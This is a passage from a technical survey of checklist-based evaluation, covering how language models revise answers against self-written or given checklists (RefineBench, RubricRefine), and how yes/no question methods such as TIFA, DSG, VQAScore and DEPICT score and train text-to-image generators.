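Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, and Lee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 (or 0.2, going by the rounded scores). The largest gain by any model was 2.6 points. Models tended to stop revising around the third or fourth turn, although none ever satisfied the full checklist on more than a third of the problems. Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

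Strict success understates the damage that unguided revision can do. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate fell from 44.8% to 34.5% over the five turns. Most of the loss came between the second and third drafts, when 19.1% of all items went from satisfied to failed and 8.1% went the other way. The model also reasoned less after the first turn, using 69.7% fewer tokens.

With feedback, the best models fixed almost everything. Of the eight open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or more, only DeepSeek-R1 got above 90%, and the four Llama models in that group finished between 59% and 70%. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result by extending it to large open-weight models.

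### Unknown criteria and unnoticed faults

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix faults but often can't identify them. The comparison between the two conditions supports the claim that models can fix faults. The claim that they often can't identify them is less certain, because in guided refinement the model is told both the grading criteria and which of them its draft failed.

A further experiment separates the two. The researchers gave two models the complete checklist before each revision, without saying which items had failed. These are the strict success rates at the fifth turn:

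| Model | No feedback | Whole checklist | Told the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

Gemini scored 63.4 points higher when told its failures than when given no feedback, and the checklist alone accounted for 44.5 of those points. For Llama, the checklist accounted for 43.6 of 65.1 points. So about two-thirds of the benefit came from having the criteria, which let the models find many of their own failures.

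Some items also give away part of the solution, because language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers. One ecology problem asks which three of eight groups of animals and plants are correctly matched to a type of mimicry or warning signal. One checklist item gives the answer, groups 1, 4 and 8. A model that fails this item and then reads it only has to copy the numbers. *Feedback Friction* (2025) designs its feedback to point out errors without revealing the answer, and reports that models struggle to make full use of it. The contrast suggests that models succeed in RefineBench partly because of how much the items reveal.

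Claude Opus 4.1 revised its responses using the same items that determined its score, so the 98.4% doesn't show that the model would do nearly as well with a checklist it wrote itself. Its own list would leave out some of those items and couldn't include facts the model didn't know.

RefineBench gives a rough idea of how an incomplete checklist would affect revision. Its partial-feedback condition made only half of each problem's checklist items available as feedback but graded responses on all of them. Models fixed the failures they were told about but still struggled with the hidden items, which suggests that feedback on some items doesn't make a model more careful in general. A self-written checklist will therefore probably help mainly with the requirements it covers.

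### Checklists that the model writes and grades itself

In *Check Your Work*, Cook and colleagues, who introduced DIVA, had a model evaluate its own response against a checklist written for the prompt, then revise the response using the result for each item. This worked better than free-form self-correction, in which the model revises its response repeatedly without a checklist.

The result doesn't contradict RefineBench, because the two studies differ in three ways. Cook and colleagues are interested in tasks where strict checking isn't feasible, while many of RefineBench's problems have a right answer that the model may not know. The checklist in *Check Your Work* reflects what a model can infer from the prompt, but RefineBench's contains information from a reference answer. RefineBench measures success by whether a response satisfies every item on a fixed list, while *Check Your Work*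 compares two ways of revising. One of these, free-form self-correction, can leave a response worse than the first draft, so beating it doesn't necessarily mean a large improvement over not revising.

*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison with a single draft and measures success independently of the checklist. A model writes code that uses several tools, such as one that looks up hotels and one that books them. Before the code is run, the same model writes a checklist from the task and the tools' documentation, grades its code against it and revises, with up to five drafts. The response succeeds if the code produces the right value when it runs.

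In one example, a user wants a hotel without a pool, and the first draft passes "-pool" to the booking tool as a preference. The code would run without an error and book the wrong hotel. The checklist catches the invalid preference, and the second draft filters out hotels with pools in a separate step.

The researchers tested seven models on a benchmark called M3ToolEval. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded:

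| Method | Average of 7 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 62 | 74 | 50 |
| Free-form revision (Self-Refine) | 64 | 71 | 71 |
| Revision after running the code | 74 | 79 | 65 |
| Revision with one shared checklist | 78 | 83 | 73 |
| Revision with a checklist for each task | 86 | 88 | 85 |
| Best of five, by the model's own rating | 62 | 75 | 53 |
| Best of five, by a checklist for each task | 69 | 76 | 50 |

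Free-form revision did worse than a single draft on five of the seven models. Revision with a checklist for each task did best on all seven, beating revision with the shared checklist by between 4 and 12 points. It even beat revision after running the code, because code that books the wrong hotel doesn't produce an error message.

GPT-4.1's code had almost the same success rate when GPT-4.1 graded it (85.2%) as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did (86.1%), so the risk that a model approves its own mistakes is less of a concern than how well the result generalises. The grader's instructions name the benchmark's hotel-booking tool and explain how to call it correctly, and most of the models improved most on travel planning. The method may do less well on tools that its designers haven't seen.

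Self-written checklists probably worked here, but not for Mistral 7B in 2024, partly because the newer models are much better graders. The tool documentation also matters because it gives the checklist facts from outside the model. To test this, LeVine and colleagues replaced the parameter names in the documentation with wrong ones. GPT-4o then succeeded on 60.0% of tasks with one draft and 42.1% with revision, because the checklist repeated the wrong names and the model rewrote correct code to match. Shortening the documentation lowered the scores both with and without revision, but revision still scored much higher than a single draft.

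A self-written checklist can also do harm when the documentation is correct. On API-Bank, where most tasks need only one tool call, revision lowered the success rate from about 72% to 69%. In a typical error, changing a registration had come up earlier in the conversation, and the user now wanted to cancel it. The correct cancellation failed the checklist, so the model changed the registration instead. The shared checklist avoided most of these errors because it didn't specify which tool to use.

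*Rubricon* similarly argues that current models can't properly judge the checklists they write, so asking a model to criticise its own checklist brings limited gains. Its method instead checks how each version scores example responses.

### Revising compared with selecting

In the M3ToolEval results, a checklist for each task helped revision much more than selection. Choosing the best of five drafts by checklist beat a single draft by 7 points on average, while revision beat it by 24. Adding a checklist to selection didn't help the two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6-27B.

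LeVine and colleagues attribute this to the different demands each method places on the grader. Selection requires scores that rank the candidates correctly, including the mediocre ones, while revision requires a useful description of what is wrong and a top score that reliably means the code is ready. Gemma's scores were unreliable in the middle of the range, but 87% of the code it gave full marks succeeded.

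Revision also took fewer calls and less time, because about 90% of tasks needed no more than two rounds. By the count above, a task that stops at the second draft takes five calls, while best-of-five takes 11. With GPT-4.1, revision averaged 30.0 seconds per task, while selection by checklist averaged 76.6 seconds. This advantage depends on the grader recognising a finished response. If the grader keeps finding faults, revision uses all of its rounds and the advantage disappears.

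Responses often tie when they are compared by pass rate on a short checklist, as three of the five Paris responses did. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge reads the whole list but gives each response one score from 0 to 100, which takes one call per response and should produce fewer ties. If two responses still tie for the highest score, the method keeps the one generated first. The study also reserves a checklist for selection and has a separate grader score the chosen response. This avoids the problem in RefineBench, where the same items guide the revisions and determine the final score.

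More samples also give the judge more chances to overrate a response, as with the two graders in the RUBRIC-ARROW study whose choices got worse after eight samples.

Selected responses can also be used as training data. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a 2026 method that uses written criteria to choose which of a coding agent's attempts to fine-tune on. The method significantly outperformed choosing attempts by final test scores, which show only whether the code worked, not how the agent produced it.

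### Spending the same computation on more samples

A fair comparison has to count the computation used for grading and rewriting. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared several methods at the same number of generated tokens, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. No method was significantly better than plain repeated sampling, and six were significantly worse. All six asked the model to judge or rewrite its own output. The paper calls the overall pattern suggestive (p = 0.06). Self-Refine and Reflexion, the two methods in its title, use free-form criticism instead of checklists. But the same concern applies to checklists, since a developer who can make 11 calls could use most of them to generate new responses.

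Most of the improvement from revision usually comes in the first round or two. On RefineBench, Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 80 points, 63 of them in its first revision. On M3ToolEval, nearly all of the gain from checklist revision came in the first round. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) had three newer small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, revise programs to make them more efficient. Most of the improvement came within the first three or four of ten rounds, while the cost rose about linearly throughout.

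The models tested in RefineBench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at revising. *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under many constraints, gives models detailed feedback whenever they break one. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at correcting its errors than the other models. Most models still left many errors uncorrected, especially when the constraints concerned their behaviour or the form of their response. Extra reasoning helped some models correct errors but made others worse at it. *CCTU* attributes the decline to models reasoning their way further into a mistaken approach.

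## Checking generated images against their prompts with yes/no questions

A checklist can grade a generated image in much the same way as a text response. A language model splits the prompt into questions, and the judge, a *vision-language model* that accepts images as well as text, answers them based on the image. The score is the share of questions that get the expected answer, which is the pass rate if the expected answer is always yes.

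The score measures *faithfulness*, meaning how well the image matches the prompt. It doesn't cover beauty, so an ugly picture can get full marks.

### TIFA

When TIFA appeared in 2023, a common automatic measure was CLIPScore, which converts the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The resulting score doesn't identify what is wrong with an image, and the model behind it is bad at counting.

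*TIFA* replaced the single number with questions. For the prompt "A photo of three dogs", it works like this:

1. **Find the elements.** GPT-3 lists the parts of the prompt: "photo", "three" and "dogs".
2. **Write the questions.** GPT-3 writes two questions with answers for each element. For "three", they are "Are there three dogs?" (yes) and "How many dogs are there?" (three, from a choice of one to four).
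3. **Filter them.** A separate question-answering model, UnifiedQA, answers each question from the prompt alone. TIFA drops the question if the two models disagree.
4. **Look at the image.** The judge answers the remaining questions.

If $A_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$ and $\hat A_i$ is the judge's answer, the score for a prompt $T$ and an image $I$ is

$$\text{faithfulness}(T,I)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat A_i=A_i],$$

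where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. About a third of TIFA's questions are multiple choice, but most later methods use only yes/no questions.

The filter removes bad questions well. People checked 1,000 of the questions that passed it and found only seven unreasonable. But like RefineBench's filter for text checklists, it can't add a question that GPT-3 left out.

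To compare TIFA with human judgment, the researchers had people rate 800 images from 1 to 5. TIFA's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, while CLIPScore's was 0.33. The comparison favours TIFA somewhat, because raters were instructed to consider how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, which is nearly what TIFA counts.

The researchers also had people answer some of the questions. The best of five judges, mPLUG, matched people's answers 84.5% of the time. When mPLUG gave an unexpected answer, the image was usually wrong, and mPLUG was mistaken in fewer than a quarter of these cases.

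### Question dependency

Judges can contradict themselves when they answer questions separately. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, describe judges that answer no to "Is there a motorcycle?" and then yes to "Is the motorcycle blue?" Their method, DSG, prevents this by counting a question only if the judge has answered yes to the questions it depends on.

DSG uses a language model in three steps. The model lists the facts in the prompt, which can be objects, attributes, relations or properties of the whole image such as its lighting. It turns each fact into a yes/no question, then records which questions depend on which. The prompt "a red bicycle to the left of a blue dog" gives five questions. Suppose the image shows a red bicycle and no dog:

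| Question | Depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a bicycle? | Nothing | Yes |
| 2. Is the bicycle red? | 1 | Yes |
| 3. Is there a dog? | Nothing | No |
| 4. Is the dog blue? | 3 | No credit |
| 5. Is the bicycle to the left of the dog? | 1 and 3 | No credit |

The image satisfies two of the five questions, so it scores 0.4. If the judge had answered questions 4 and 5 anyway and wrongly said yes to both, the score would have been 0.8. The unanswered questions have to count as failures, because leaving them out would raise the score to 2/3.

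The rule only protects the score from the judge's mistakes, since a perfect judge would never say that a missing dog is blue. With or without the rule, an image with no dog should fail three questions, and an image with a brown dog should fail one. That difference seems reasonable for images, and TIFA's guidelines also required human raters to treat a missing object's attributes as missing.

*WeGenBench* (2026) puts the rule into the judge's instructions instead. For each question, the judge must first look for the object in the image and answer 0 if it isn't there. This is simpler because nobody has to record the dependencies, but it relies on the judge to apply the rule consistently.

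DSG's questions are also more often atomic and unique than TIFA's. Experts who reviewed the questions for 30 prompts found that 96.5% of DSG's questions were atomic, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. They rated 97.5% of DSG's questions as unique, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's. TIFA's lower uniqueness is expected, because it is designed to generate two questions about each element.

Cleaner questions give better scores with some judges but not others. With PaLI as the judge, DSG's correlation with human ratings was 0.57 and TIFA's was 0.43. With InstructBLIP, TIFA was slightly ahead, at 0.46 to 0.44. With mPLUG, TIFA's correlation was 0.35 in this study but 0.60 in the original paper, although both used the same 160 prompts. Different versions of the judge or different human ratings may explain the gap, so comparing correlations from separate papers is risky.

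### VQAScore's single question

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, argue against splitting the prompt at all. Their method, VQAScore, asks one question about the whole prompt and uses the judge's probability of answering yes:

$$\text{VQAScore}(I,T)=P(\text{“Yes”}\mid I,\ \text{“Does this figure show }T\text{?”}).$$

Splitting a prompt into separate questions can make it unclear who is doing what. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG generated the questions "is the someone talking on the phone?" and "is the someone talking angrily?", which don't specify which person they mean. VQAScore instead keeps the whole prompt in a single question.

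Prompts like this come from Winoground, a test in which each example has two images and two captions, usually with the same words in a different order. A method passes an example only if its scores match both captions to the right images. Lin and colleagues ran each method with the same three judges, including their own, CLIP-FlanT5. These are the percentages of examples passed:

| Judge | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore |
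|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 14.5 | 14.0 | 28.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 29.8 |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 46.0 |

The methods that split the prompt did no better than guessing, which scores 16.7, while people score 85.5. On five sets of human judgments with more ordinary prompts, VQAScore's lead over DSG was smaller, ranging from 1.6 to 12.1 points when both used LLaVA-1.5 as the judge.

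However, the methods differ in more than the number of questions. VQAScore uses a probability, while TIFA and DSG count each answer as right or wrong. Two images that get the same answers therefore tie under TIFA and DSG, and Winoground counts a tie as a failure. LLaVA-1.5 made ties more likely by answering yes to 80% of the DSG questions whose correct answer was no.

A later experiment separates the two differences. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave a much newer judge, Qwen3.5-27B, one set of questions and scored its answers in two ways. Using plain yes/no answers, it passed 48.5% of Winoground examples, and using probabilities, it passed 64.8%. VQAScore passed 75.5% with the same judge. So more than half of VQAScore's advantage over plain yes/no answers in this setting came from using probabilities, and the rest came from keeping the prompt whole.

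### Combining both scores in DEPICT

Ramos and colleagues identify another problem with splitting prompts. DSG and many later methods treat yes as the right answer to every question. If the prompt is "a street with no cars" and the question generator writes "Are there cars in the street?", the right answer is no, so a correct image loses credit.

DEPICT, published in October 2026, has the judge answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. Let $p_k$ be the probability of yes from the image and $q_k$ the probability of yes from the prompt. If yes and no are the only possible answers, the score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

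$$a_k=p_kq_k+(1-p_k)(1-q_k).$$

For the question about cars, the judge might give $q_k=0.05$ from the prompt and $p_k=0.10$ from an image of an empty street. The agreement is then 0.86, while a method that always treats yes as the correct answer would give the image 0.10. For an image of a street full of cars, with $p_k=0.95$, the agreement falls to about 0.10.

DEPICT weights each question by $|2q_k-1|$, which is close to 1 when the prompt clearly settles the answer and 0 when the judge rates yes and no equally likely. This reduces the influence of questions about things the prompt never mentions. DEPICT then takes the weighted average of the agreement scores and averages that with VQAScore.

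The next table compares the methods, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge for each. Soft-TIFA uses DEPICT's questions but averages the probabilities of a "yes" answer. The first three columns give Spearman correlations with human ratings, and the other two give accuracy. NegBench tests whether a method can pick the right caption for an image when some captions mention things that are not in the image.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA's prompts | RichHF | Winoground (%) | NegBench (%) |
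|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5 | 34.7 |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8 | 19.1 |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5 | 84.7 |
| Agreement only | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 65.8 | 88.3 |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5 | 86.9 |

The paper emphasises the rise in NegBench accuracy from 19% to 88%, a real improvement over methods that always expect yes. But VQAScore already reached 84.7%, because its one question includes the word "no". A question generator could also avoid much of the problem by writing "Is the street free of cars?", just as the Paris checklist includes a question about whether the response avoids the word "travel".

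DEPICT correlates best with all three sets of human ratings, but it leads the next best method by only 0.011 to 0.022, and the lead is statistically significant only on GenAI-Bench. The advantage is more convincing across the eleven judges that Ramos and colleagues tried on five tests each. DEPICT beat the strongest alternative in 43 of the 55 comparisons, and 23 of those wins were statistically significant.

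Combining the overall score and the agreement score helps because their errors differ. On GenAI-Bench, the two scores ranked 19% of image pairs differently. In those pairs, the combined score matched people's judgments 60% of the time, compared with 53% for the overall score and 47% for the agreement score.

Agreement between the answers can be misleading because the same model answers from the image and from the prompt. An assumption that affects both answers can make a wrong answer look like a match. Using two different models would reduce this risk but cost more.

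### Arena-T2I Hard

Older image benchmarks have become too easy. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading image generators on DSG's prompts, and all scored between 0.84 and 0.95. The researchers, from UCLA and the company Arena, built a harder test from prompts users had submitted to Arena's public leaderboard, where they vote between pairs of images.

The 310 prompts average about 430 words and 30 questions. One describes a full-body portrait of a young woman, with details such as two pupils in each iris and the exact words of a tattoo. Gemini 3 Pro's image model came first overall with 0.855, and Ideogram 3 came last with 0.523. On the prompts mostly about written text, scores ranged from 0.471 to 0.906, a wider range than in any other category.

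The most popular models didn't always follow prompts most closely. Recraft V4 ranked fourth of the 11 models on this test, but 29th on Arena's public leaderboard at the time of the comparison. Arena voters may care more about how an image looks than whether it includes all 30 details, and few would check them all.

The ranking doesn't seem to depend on which model writes the questions. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead of Gemini 3 Pro, scores fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no model moved more than one place. But the judge was a Gemini model both times, so this check can't rule out a bias towards Gemini's images.

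### Training with checklists and preferences

Ban and colleagues also used their checklists to train two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, with a version of GRPO. The generator made 24 images for each of about 10,000 prompts, and a judge answered the checklist questions for each image. If an object was missing, every question that depended on it counted as failed.

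They combined the checklist with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Adding the two rewards directly can let the one with the larger spread dominate, so they calculated GRPO's advantage separately for each reward and then added the two advantages.

These are the trained models' scores on Arena-T2I Hard:

| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
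| Untrained model | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| HPSv3, a newer reward model | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| Four reward models together | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| Checklist and PickScore | 0.405 | 0.529 |

The combination raised scores by about eight points on both generators, while HPSv3 made Stable Diffusion less faithful to its prompts. Adding more reward models didn't help, probably because they all give higher scores to attractive images.

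Training FLUX.1-dev on the checklist alone, by contrast, raised the checklist score on separate prompts by 6.8% but lowered the PickScore by 2.5%. Training it on both rewards raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the PickScore by 3.5%.

The benchmark's questions resemble those used in training, so human votes are a more independent test. People preferred the Stable Diffusion model trained with both rewards to the untrained one in 55.9% of comparisons, and to the one trained only on PickScore in 56.2%. With a few hundred votes behind each percentage, chance alone could account for about five points above 50%, so the gains are probably real but modest.

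Other versions of the checklist did worse in direct comparisons with the full method, where an equal method would win 50%:

- Without question dependency, the model won 45.8%.
- With the same 15 general questions for every prompt, it won 46.6%.
- With questions about beauty in place of PickScore, it won 48.3% and needed about ten times as much computation.

Question dependency mattered most, although removing it changed neither the questions nor the judge. This makes sense because, without it, a generator can be rewarded repeatedly during training for the colour of objects it never drew. Questions about beauty probably did worse than PickScore because people can recognise an attractive image more easily than they can describe what makes it attractive.

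### Stronger generators and changes in appearance

In October 2026, a partly overlapping team applied the idea to stronger generators in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). They used 182,230 questions for 10,000 prompts, with an average of 18.2 per prompt and a maximum of 70. As before, when an image fails a parent question, it also fails the questions that depend on it. They also trained a new reward model for preferences on about five million votes from Arena's users.

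They also introduced a second checklist of 26,213 questions about things the image *shouldn't* contain. For example, a prompt for a logo with no background gets a question about whether the background is plain. The questions apply only to prompts that call for strict adherence, because a looser prompt such as "cat in red moccasins" allows the generator to add a setting.

The table shows how often two language-model judges preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev to the original on 1,000 prompts:

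| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preferences only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Checklist and preferences | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| With questions about unwanted additions | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| Final model | 66.0 | 57.2 |

Both judges preferred the original model to the one trained on the checklist alone. Combining the two rewards worked much better than using either one, but the judges' results differ on how much the later additions helped. The Gemini figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same judge and prompts to choose the best of several saved versions.

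Training only on the preference reward produced images that had generic decoration and left out requested objects. With only the checklist reward, fine detail was washed out and the requested style or scenery was sometimes lost.

With both rewards, the requested objects returned, but the images could become cluttered. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that the model adds such objects to make the requested ones easier to recognise. The questions about unwanted additions reduced the clutter, but applying them to every prompt could turn a detailed background into a flat white one.

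The researchers found two further problems in 205 of the trained model's failures. The model added meaningless text to images, such as random letters on a napkin, and it made illustrations look like photographs. They added detectors for both. If a detector finds a problem, it cancels any positive preference reward for that image, but avoiding the problem adds no reward. This method had a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% for rewarding the model for passing the detectors.

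The models trained with and without the detectors were about equally good overall but failed on different prompts. Averaging their parameter changes gave the final model in the table.

On Arena's live leaderboard, the final model scored 1,202 and the original 1,133. Under the usual formula for Elo ratings, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of votes. Part of this gain may come from training the preference model on votes from the same site's users.

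The method was less reliable on another generator, Ideogram 4. The model trained with the checklist and preferences won only 40.1% of comparisons against the original when Gemini was the judge, and 57.9% when GPT-5.4 was. Training with the questions about unwanted additions as well raised these win rates to 55.3% and 62.3%. The resulting model scored about 20 points higher than the original on the live leaderboard, which corresponds to winning roughly 53% of votes against it.

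The image generator *WeLM-Image* (2026) also uses a checklist for faithfulness to the prompt and separate rewards for beauty, written text and natural appearance. Developers can therefore choose a suitable kind of grader for each quality, but they still have to decide how to balance the results.

### Judge errors and missing questions

A checklist score for an image is only as good as the judge's eyesight. Cho and colleagues compared PaLI's answers with people's on images from three generators. These are the rates of agreement for some types of question:

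| Question type | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Colour | 83.6 |
| Whole objects | 82.6 |
| Spatial relations | 78.3 |
| Counting | 67.4 |
| Shape | 53.9 |
| Artistic style | 21.1 |
| Written text | 13.7 |

PaLI nearly always answered yes to questions about written text if the image contained any text. Its errors raised the generators' average scores to above 80%, while people gave them between 59% and 66%. It still ranked the three generators in the same order as people did. Some questions were difficult for everyone, such as whether an image is "highly detailed" or has 8K resolution.

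Judges have since improved. On 1,810 questions labelled by one person for *Arena-T2I Hard*, Gemini 3 Flash was 93.0% accurate and Qwen3.5-27B was 91.9%. But about 70% of the correct answers were yes, so a judge that always answered yes would have been about 70% accurate. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B still accepted 15% to 19% of wrong or missing details, and a weaker judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted about half.

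Errors like these do more damage when a judge also chooses the images. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a vision-language model picks the best of several images, and a similar model judges the picks. The judge approves many wrong choices that people catch. A judge from another model family makes the same kind of mistake on the same questions. Switching judges is therefore a weak safeguard, and developers still need people to check some of the selected images.

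Missing questions are a problem for images too. A generator could draw the red bicycle with three wheels and still satisfy all five questions. Omissions are more likely with long prompts. Neither study by Ban's teams had people check whether the training questions covered everything in the prompts.

Questions can also test for the wrong things. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) examines prompts with figurative language. For "a sprinter who is a cheetah on the track", a simple checklist might include a question about whether there is a cheetah, which would reward an image of a real cheetah beside the runner. The paper instead uses four questions per prompt to check whether the intended subject is present, the comparison stays figurative, the scene is plausible and the image conveys the meaning.

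### What carries over to text

Dependencies between questions can also be used for text with little change. The hotel-review checklist in InFoBench has one question about whether there is a summary and another about whether it is two sentences long. If the summary is missing, a judge could mistake the last two sentences of a review for it and give credit for the length. Making the length question depend on the summary question prevents this. CM2 already uses such a rule to train agents, but most checklist training for text treats every item as independent.

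Combining a checklist with a preference reward also looks promising for text, since RLCF and the Skywork reward model did best on different kinds of benchmarks. Calculating a separate advantage for each reward would be easy to try, although a text reward model might reintroduce a bias toward long answers.

Other lessons from checking images transfer less well to text. Most questions about an image concern what is visible in it, whereas a text checklist often has to cover whether a claim is true or an argument is sound, which the judge can't settle just by reading the response. Exact requirements are easier to check in text, because a program can count words perfectly, while even a good vision-language model can miscount the objects in an image.
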